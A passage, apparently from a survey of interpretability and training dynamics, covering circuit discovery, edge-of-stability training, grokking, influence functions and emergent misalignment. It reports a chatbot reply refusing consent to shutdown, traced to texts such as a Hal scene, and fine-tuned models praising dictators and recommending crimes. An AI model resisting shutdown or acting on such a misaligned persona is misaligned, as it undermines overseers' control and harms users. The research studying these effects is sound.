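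A further experiment split the model's whole representation of a concept into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping that part succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. So the lens finds the part that controls what the model can report, but leaves out most of the rest, including whatever the model uses to follow grammar or choose a tense without naming it.

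*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* argues that the lens finds a computation's variables but not the steps that connect them. An investigator who sees "nine" and then "seven" can guess that the model subtracted 2, but the lens doesn't show how.

The basic J-lens also misses concepts that take several tokens to write, because each of its directions belongs to a single token. Barez and colleagues add that the readings from Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. The lens may also suit some models better than others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens on two old, small models and found it worse at all 11 layers of one and 22 of the 23 layers of the other. Those models are much weaker than Sonnet 4.5, so this result doesn't refute the swap experiments, but it does undermine the idea that the J-lens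 is always better than the logit lens.

Researchers have already revised it. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) broke the average down mathematically into predictions about the near future and about a small number of concepts, then used this analysis to improve the readings. The R-lens changes how the sensitivities pass back through the layers, to make readings from early layers more faithful. Ayonrinde and Lindsey built on it for their J++ lens, which mostly discards noisy positions. They sort activations into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster and learn how much weight to give each one. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still one fixed matrix per layer, so it shares the limitation in the table above.

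### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Better tools might eventually remove many of these problems, but the evidence might still fit more than one explanation, no matter how good the tools are.

For example, the two-neuron network outputs 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, if each input can only be 0 or 1. One neuron turns on for the inputs (1, 0) and the other for (0, 1). One investigator might say that the output checks whether *at least* one neuron is on, and another that it checks whether *exactly* one is on. Both descriptions are right for all four possible inputs, because they differ only when both neurons are on, which no input causes. Forcing both neurons on doesn't settle which description is right, because the output is then 2, which neither predicts.

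Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for competing explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. A mechanistic explanation has to specify an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out, and they found that neither was unique. Several different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't identify a unique explanation either, because incompatible algorithms passed the same causal tests.

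These networks were small enough to search thoroughly, and their behaviour consisted of a few zeros and ones. A language model's behaviour is much more varied, which should rule out many false explanations, but the model also has vastly more parts that could be combined into a false explanation. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. Still, the result shows that passing the usual tests doesn't prove an explanation is the only one.

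If two explanations agree on every input that can occur, an engineer who only wants to predict the output can use either. But researchers can test a language model on only a tiny share of possible inputs, and two explanations that agree on the tested inputs may differ on others.

### How hard is the search?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how much computation it takes to find a circuit at all. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a separate part, and proved results about many versions of the problem. For a single input, these include:

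| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output on its own | NP-complete |
| Find a limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find a limited number of neurons to patch so that other inputs give this output | NP-complete |
| Confirm that removing up to k neurons from a chosen set never changes the output | coNP-complete |
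| Find a circuit that gives the same output, and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time |

*Polynomial time* means the work grows manageably with the size of the network. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. CoNP-complete problems are equally hard, but a computer can quickly check a counterexample rather than a solution. Trying every possibility is impractical, since even a network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible groups of ten.

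Finding the smallest circuit that accounts for a particular output is hard even in a shallow network. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several kinds of approximation are also intractable, so settling for a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't remove the difficulty. Finding a small circuit that works for *every* input is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit may require going through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why a circuit can match a model on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

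The last task in the table is easier because it has weaker requirements. One method is to remove neurons one by one, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the neuron whose removal changed the output is necessary to that circuit. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs. The circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful, and a different order may produce a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automatic method for finding circuits works similarly, which would explain why its results can be useful without being minimal or consistent.

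These are worst-case results. They rule out a fast method that works on every network (assuming P ≠ NP), including networks designed to be as confusing as possible, but trained networks may be easier. Engineers routinely solve large cases of other NP-complete problems, such as scheduling, because real cases have structure that a program can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure too, but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Those methods might be failing for other reasons, though. The theorems also mostly concern circuits of limited size that reproduce an output exactly, and an investigator may be content with a larger circuit that is approximately right.

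Some of the hard tasks become feasible when the investigator can narrow the search. If a chosen set of neurons is small, an investigator can check whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of them. The same is true of attention heads. GPT-2 small's three main heads and eight backups have 2,048 possible combinations, which a computer can test quickly on a prompt once someone knows which eleven heads to test.

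## Why is it hard to follow how training shapes a network?

An engineer who had found every circuit in a finished network could still ask how the circuits got there. Training repeats the gradient descent step over and over:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) lists all the weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size. Engineers choose the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and they can record every weight after every step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. But this kind of complexity counts as opacity under Humphreys's definition, because nobody can pick the relevant facts out of the record.

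The gradient for one weight depends on the current values of all the others, which depend on all the earlier training steps. Explaining why a weight ended at 0.3 and not at 0.5 therefore requires the network's whole training history, even if the network has only two weights.

### A network with two weights

Take the network y = w₁w₂x and train it on a single example, where x is 1 and the right output is 4. The loss is

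L = ½(w₁w₂ − 4)².

Any two weights whose product is 4, such as (2, 2) or (4, 1), solve the task perfectly. They all compute y = 4x, so the loss is the same for every such pair.

Write e for the error, w₁w₂ − 4. The gradient is e·w₂ for the first weight and e·w₁ for the second. If the steps are extremely small, the weights follow a smooth path called *gradient flow*, along which w₁ changes at the rate −e·w₂ and w₂ at the rate −e·w₁. The difference between their squares then changes at the rate

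2w₁(−e·w₂) − 2w₂(−e·w₁) = 0.

So w₁² − w₂² never changes, and the starting point alone determines which solution training finds. If training starts at (1, 0), this difference stays at 1. The only positive weights with that difference and a product of 4 are roughly (2.13, 1.88), so training ends there. If training starts at (3, 0), the difference stays at 9, and the weights end near (3.24, 1.23).

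A log of the first run would contain every value the weights took from (1, 0) to (2.13, 1.88), but the reason they stopped there instead of at (2, 2) wouldn't be in any single entry. It is a property of the whole path, and somebody had to notice it.

Larger networks have similar laws. Simon and colleagues describe one for networks without nonlinear functions, in which WₗWₗᵀ − Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ stays fixed for each pair of neighbouring layers. The two-weight law is the smallest case. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons leads to another law for each neuron, but one law barely constrains the thousands of weights attached to that neuron. These laws also hold only approximately in ordinary training, because it takes larger steps and computes each one from a small batch of examples.

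The starting conditions can also affect what a network learns, not just which weights it uses. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they scaled the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew a lot and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When they scaled the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Someone inspecting the weights could find the three imitated neurons in the first case, but the second network contained no such structure.

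Events early in a training run can also have lasting effects. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor-quality data did permanent damage when it was used early in training but not when it was used later.

### The edge of stability

Gradient flow assumes tiny steps, but engineers use larger ones to save time. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½ax², where a is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies x by 1 − ηa, where η is the step size. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. A step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, so every jump is bigger than the last. Training on this bowl diverges whenever a is greater than 2/η.

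The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions. Researchers call the largest curvature the *sharpness* (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). According to textbook theory, training works only if the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found otherwise. They trained a small image classifier on 5,000 photographs, using all of them to compute each step. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction. The jumps grew, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at about 200 or just above, and the loss kept falling in the long run,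 with many short rises. When the researchers raised the threshold to 300 by reducing the step size, the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped near 300. They saw the same pattern in many architectures.

The two-weight network helps to show why larger steps change the result. The sharpness of any of its solutions is w₁² + w₂², which is about 12.0 at (3.24, 1.23). With a step size of 0.2, the threshold is 10, so training can't settle there. Starting from (3, 0), the weights jump to (3, 2.4) and then to (1.46, 0.48), while the loss goes from 8 to 5.1 and back up to 5.4. They end at a flatter solution:

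| Start | Step size | End | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Tiny | (2.13, 1.88) | 8.1 |
| (3, 0) | Tiny | (3.24, 1.23) | 12.0 |
| (3, 0) | 0.2 | (2.13, 1.88) | 8.1 |

Each step of size η multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e². That factor is almost 1 if the steps are tiny, but here the first step reduces the difference from 9 to 3.24. Solutions with a smaller difference are flatter, so large errors push the weights towards solutions flat enough to settle in.

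#### Central flows

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this effect. Suppose the weights are jumping a distance x to either side of the bottom of a valley. The part of the gradient proportional to x changes sign with each jump, so it averages out. But the gradient also contains the term ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness, which has the same sign on both sides. The jumps therefore push the weights towards lower sharpness. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the jumps die down and the sharpness can rise again.

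Following every jump is difficult, and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead describe the average path, which they call the *central flow*. If the weights are jumping in only one direction, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². They work out σ² from the fact that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value makes the downward push from the jumps cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise.

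In tests on six architectures, including a small transformer, central flows generally stayed close to the real weights throughout training and predicted the smoothed loss curve. They were less accurate for large step sizes and for networks with ReLUs. The method also requires each training step to use all the data, and calculating the flow is feasible only for small networks.

Their derivation was informal. An earlier paper, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), had proved that training on one simple function ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Later work has tried to make the derivation more rigorous. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) models the loss as a steep valley with a gently sloping floor and derives the central flow as the limit as the valley gets steeper.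 In this model, the jumps are fastest, they grow and shrink more slowly, and the drift along the floor is slowest. Berthier doesn't prove convergence and mentions artificial examples where the prediction fails. A rival model, *Edge Flow* (2026), also reproduces the brief overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the threshold, which the central flow leaves out.

#### Language models at the edge

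Developers train language models on small batches, with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the definition of the edge of stability to these conditions and tested models with up to 787 million parameters. Most of the training in these tests took place at the edge, except when the step size was small enough, as it often is late in a run, or the batches were too small.

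They also found directions in which the loss curved downwards, like the top of a hill. In those directions, an approximation based on curvature predicts that the weights will diverge at *any* step size, but the real weights didn't. So even over a short stretch of training, a standard approximation can be wrong about something as basic as whether training is stable.

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Muon, a newer optimiser, on models with up to a billion parameters. A generalised measure of sharpness still levelled off, but it did not explain how the loss behaved or how successive updates aligned.

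Researchers can therefore often predict how sharp the loss will become, but they don't know why the sharpness rises. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with tiny steps and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) sets out conditions for the rise, including that the model would stabilise at a higher sharpness than it starts with. Central flows also treat the loss as a black box. They predict the path of the weights but don't show which features or circuits the network acquires.

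### Grokking

A loss curve can stay nearly flat while the weights change steadily. If both weights of the two-weight network start at 0.01, their product p grows under gradient flow at the rate 2p(4 − p). The product takes 1.05 units of time to reach a tenth of its target of 4, and only 0.55 more to reach nine tenths. The loss curve therefore shows a long plateau and then a sudden drop, although at first the weights grow by the same percentage in every unit of time. Plotting the logarithm of the weights would show this growth during the plateau, making it possible to anticipate the drop.

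In *grokking*, a network's performance on new examples plateaus before it improves. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks could go from random guesses to perfect answers on new examples long after they had memorized the training examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens between a network fitting its training data and succeeding on new data. They trained a one-layer transformer on *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

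By then it was adding numbers by rotation. It placed the numbers around a circle, so that each number a became an angle, 2πka/113, for some whole number k. Adding two angles automatically wraps around the circle, just as modular addition does. The network then gave each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart. The network added up the scores for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

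Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to chance, while removing all the others made it slightly *better*. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of a neural network, and it allowed Nanda and colleagues to look back at earlier stages of training. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed smoothly long before the jump in accuracy, and they divided training into three phases:

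| Phase | What happens inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | It stores the answers to the training pairs | Low |
| Circuit formation | The rotation circuit grows alongside the stored answers | Low |
| Cleanup | The stored answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100% |

The circuit existed before the jump, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the stored answers masked it. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then removed the stored answers. Training without any such pressure towards small weights did not lead to grokking. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which the memorising and generalising solutions compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

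Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression. But Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the measurements carry over to training large language models, which use far more data and repeat it much less.

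Measures like these also depend on hindsight. Researchers could calculate the loss for the five frequencies only after they knew which five the finished network used.

#### Clocks and pizzas

Even for modular addition, networks don't always learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained networks similar to Nanda's and found two main algorithms. One, the Clock algorithm, treats numbers as angles on a clock face. To add 8 and 6, it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

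The Pizza algorithm adds two numbers on a clock by finding the point halfway between them. For 8 and 6, which add up to 2 on the clock, this midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies towards 1 o'clock. These directions are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, so the line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the algorithm at once, and one copy can work for pairs where another fails.

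Small changes in a network's width or attention strength switched it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. An engineer who had fully explained one network could therefore be wrong about the next, even if it had nearly the same design and learned the same task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), researchers can explain these algorithms but cannot yet explain equally well how training leads to them.

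### Circuits that form suddenly in language models

The best-studied sudden change in language models is the formation of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head finds the earlier "A B" and raises the score of "C". Using earlier text this way is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it in 2022 by subtracting the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. According to Barez and colleagues, this measure changed sharply after the models had been trained on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the same window in which induction heads formed. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

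To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make such a circuit easier to form. One-layer models then acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is stronger evidence than removing the heads from a trained model, which shows only that the model depends on them once trained.

A network can change suddenly during training without a sudden cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over the whole run. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the critical window. Barez and colleagues cite other experiments in which many heads changed gradually and only their combined effect was abrupt. In a small model, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for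 In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the relevant weights to 19 quantities, three of which were enough to form the induction head.

Induction heads form at a fairly regular point in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a simple equation that predicts when they form from the batch size and the length of the texts, whatever the size of the model. Their formation also depends on how often pairs of words recur in the data and how reliably one word of a pair follows the other. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites an experiment on a model with three million parameters in which researchers sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads by giving some tokens more weight in the loss. Researchers now know fairly well when this circuit will form and how to interfere with it, but only after years of work on a mechanism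 they had already identified.

Other circuits can form before they have any visible effect, as in grokking. Barez and colleagues describe a model whose attention patterns began to follow sentence structure before its grammar improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another model, circuits for recalling facts formed while its factual knowledge had plateaued.

Most changes like these don't show up in the overall loss. A model may learn thousands of skills, each quite suddenly but at a different time, and their combined effect can still look like a smooth curve. Researchers can also mistake gradual improvement for a sudden jump because of how they score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 11% to 60%. Barez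 and colleagues accept that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because some also appear in smooth measures and in the activations.

### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory* is an attempt to explain such stages with one general principle. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, which applies to models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the *local learning coefficient* λ, measures how complex a solution is.

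Near a solution, the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the best form a region whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. In the two-weight network, the solutions form a curve, so the region is a thin strip along it. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If there were only one solution, at the bottom of an ordinary bowl, the region would be an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A low λ therefore means that the weights have a lot of freedom to change without affecting the loss. Unlike the sharpness, λ is the same at (2.13, 1.88) and (3.24, 1.23).

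The theory is about Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all possible weights instead of moving one set of weights downhill. For n examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per example. So Bayesian learning trades accuracy against complexity, and more data shifts the balance towards accuracy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 50:

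| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 835 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,576 | Complex |

The preference switches at about 43,000 examples, and the switch is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on these values. The theory thus predicts that learning proceeds in stages, from simple solutions to complex ones. It also predicts a preference for the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives similar predictions for systems that learn from rewards.

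Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so the theory may not apply to it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual approach: treat training as if it were Bayesian, derive predictions and test them on real networks. The main result so far is that estimates of λ in transformers change at the same points in training as known events, such as the specialisation of attention heads. This is useful because researchers can estimate λ without knowing which circuit to look for, whereas Nanda and colleagues' measures required a complete explanation of the network. But researchers can't tell from a change in λ what the network has learned. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have matched these changes to events only after training, and that nobody has yet used λ to predict an event.

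### Which features of training can researchers predict?

Predictions work best for averages over a whole network. A language model's loss falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as long as the architecture stays broadly the same. If the loss is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, a model ten times as large has a loss about 21% lower. Developers measure the exponent on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Simon and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably calculate the exponent beforehand from the data and the architecture, or say for certain why the loss follows a power law.

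Theory also helps engineers choose training settings. With ordinary scaling, the best step size gets smaller as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again at each size. *Maximal update parameterisation* rescales the starting weights and step sizes so that the best step size stays almost the same as the network widens, and engineers can search for it on a small model. For plain gradient descent on batches, doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.

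Specific abilities are harder to forecast, but researchers have made some progress. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. Researchers measured how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning, and used the results to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. However, they had to choose the ability first, so the method can't predict abilities that nobody thought to test for.

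Repeating a training run with different random starting weights shows how reliable predictions about training are. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally appear at similar stages across runs, but that some runs differ substantially. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a run to check whether theirs is one of the exceptions.

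## Can a behaviour be traced back to the training data?

A researcher can ask which training examples were responsible for a behaviour without following how training changed the weights. The ideal test is to remove an example, retrain with everything else the same, and compare the two networks. But testing a million examples this way takes a million extra training runs, which is infeasible for a large model.

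Chance also affects the comparison. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) say in *f-INE* that existing methods may rate the same example as critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore separate an example's average effect over many runs from its effect on one model. They measure the effect on one model by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the removed example differs.

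Removing one example at a time can still miss a cause. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model would not learn the fact if all 50 were removed. Backup attention heads cause the same problem when researchers remove one head at a time, because they can take over the removed head's role.

### The influence function

An *influence function* estimates the result of this test without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from weights θ* that minimise the average loss J over N examples. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε changes the quantity to minimise to

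J(θ) + εL(z, θ).

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new weights satisfy

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

If ε is tiny, the weights move by only a small amount Δθ. The first term then changes from zero to about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. This gives

Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

Each example makes up 1/N of the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N. The effect on some output f, such as the loss on a test question, is then

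Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The gradient on the right describes how hard the example pushes on each weight, and the gradient on the left describes how the output changes with each weight. The inverse Hessian between them divides the push in each direction by the curvature in that direction, which gives how far the weights move. If an example pushes equally hard in two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the weights move 100 times as far in the second, because the loss on the other examples rises much more slowly there.

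Suppose a model has a single weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − z)², and is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula divides this by the curvature and the number of examples, so it predicts that removing the example will change θ by −1, to 2. Retraining gives 1.5. The estimate is poor because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data, and this removes a third of it. With 1,000 examples, the predicted change would be off by 0.1%.

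### Approximations for large networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. The two-weight network instead has a curve of best settings, and the loss has zero curvature along it, so H has no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and some curvatures may then be negative.

Grosse and colleagues used the common remedy of replacing H with the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and never has negative curvature. They also added a small constant, called damping, to every curvature. The formula then works, but it estimates something different, namely what would happen if someone adjusted the finished network to fit one example better while keeping its weights and outputs close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to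 miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganisation that occurs in grokking.

The matrix is also enormous, and would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries replace one of a trillion. EK-FAC then uses data to correct the curvature along each eigenvector of the approximate matrix.

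Grosse and colleagues used this method to investigate a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in Connecticut after the American Revolution. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

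They also found that influence was usually spread over many texts, and that it fell almost to zero when phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt. However, they studied only the MLP layers and searched only a fraction of the training data. They checked their estimates against the adjusted-network question, not against retraining. The Hal scene therefore seems to push the finished model towards the reply, but nobody knows whether a model trained without it would have answered differently.

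### Do the estimates match retraining?

Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions directly by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. Their own method, MAGIC, avoids the Hessian. It works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in the importance of each example. On a small image classifier, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. (*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset.)

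Achieving this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each output explained. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by measuring combinations of outputs. The exact method had a correlation above 0.99 on a language model with 92 million parameters. When they used 50 backward passes to cover 500 outputs, instead of one pass for each, the correlation fell to 0.39. With 100 passes, it was 0.55. Both teams' language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show that anyone can trace an output to the trillions of tokens in a large model's original training data.

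Predicting small changes in loss is also different from finding the documents that taught a model something. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so it was known which documents contained each fact. In one task, TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document but less than 10% when each appeared in 50, while a keyword search did well throughout.

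Yu and colleagues attribute much of this failure to averaging scores over whole documents when only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss adds to the problem because its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. On a separate benchmark, they then deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained. With EK-FAC, accuracy dropped by 46% using the corrected scores, compared with 30% using the original ones, so the corrected scores had found more of the documents that mattered.

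Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) studied original training rather than fine-tuning in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself". The texts that influence functions selected were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) retrained 270 small models to validate its method, but notes that this doesn't show that an example's score predicts the size of its effect. A high score is a good reason to test a document by retraining, but it doesn't replace the test.

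### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Attribution starts with a behaviour and looks for its causes. Developers would also like to read a dataset before training and predict how the model will behave. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that such predictions can fail badly. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how the models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

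The misaligned answers made up 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had preregistered. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't cause it. Training on insecure code nearly identical to the original mostly didn't either when the code was presented as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the change.

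*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones, so a reviewer who looked only for glaring errors could approve the more harmful dataset.

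#### A persona already in the model?

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. Among the latents that became more active, they found one they labelled "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written answer. They therefore suggest that training may draw on a representation of misaligned behaviour the model already has.

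Nadaf tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and the differences in its residual stream gave a small set of "persona" directions. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
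|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the persona directions removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Removing the same number of random directions during fine-tuning made no difference. These results show that the chosen directions can cause misalignment. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning spreads misalignment *through* those directions, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which left it with no bad advice to generalise from.

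Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in the model's answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, while the educational version produced 4.5–8.0%. The expected difference appeared only when Nadaf measured the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more with ordinary insecure code than with the educational version.

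Other evidence also suggests that the original model matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially with the judge or the threshold, and the measure did not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability.

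#### Which examples do the damage?

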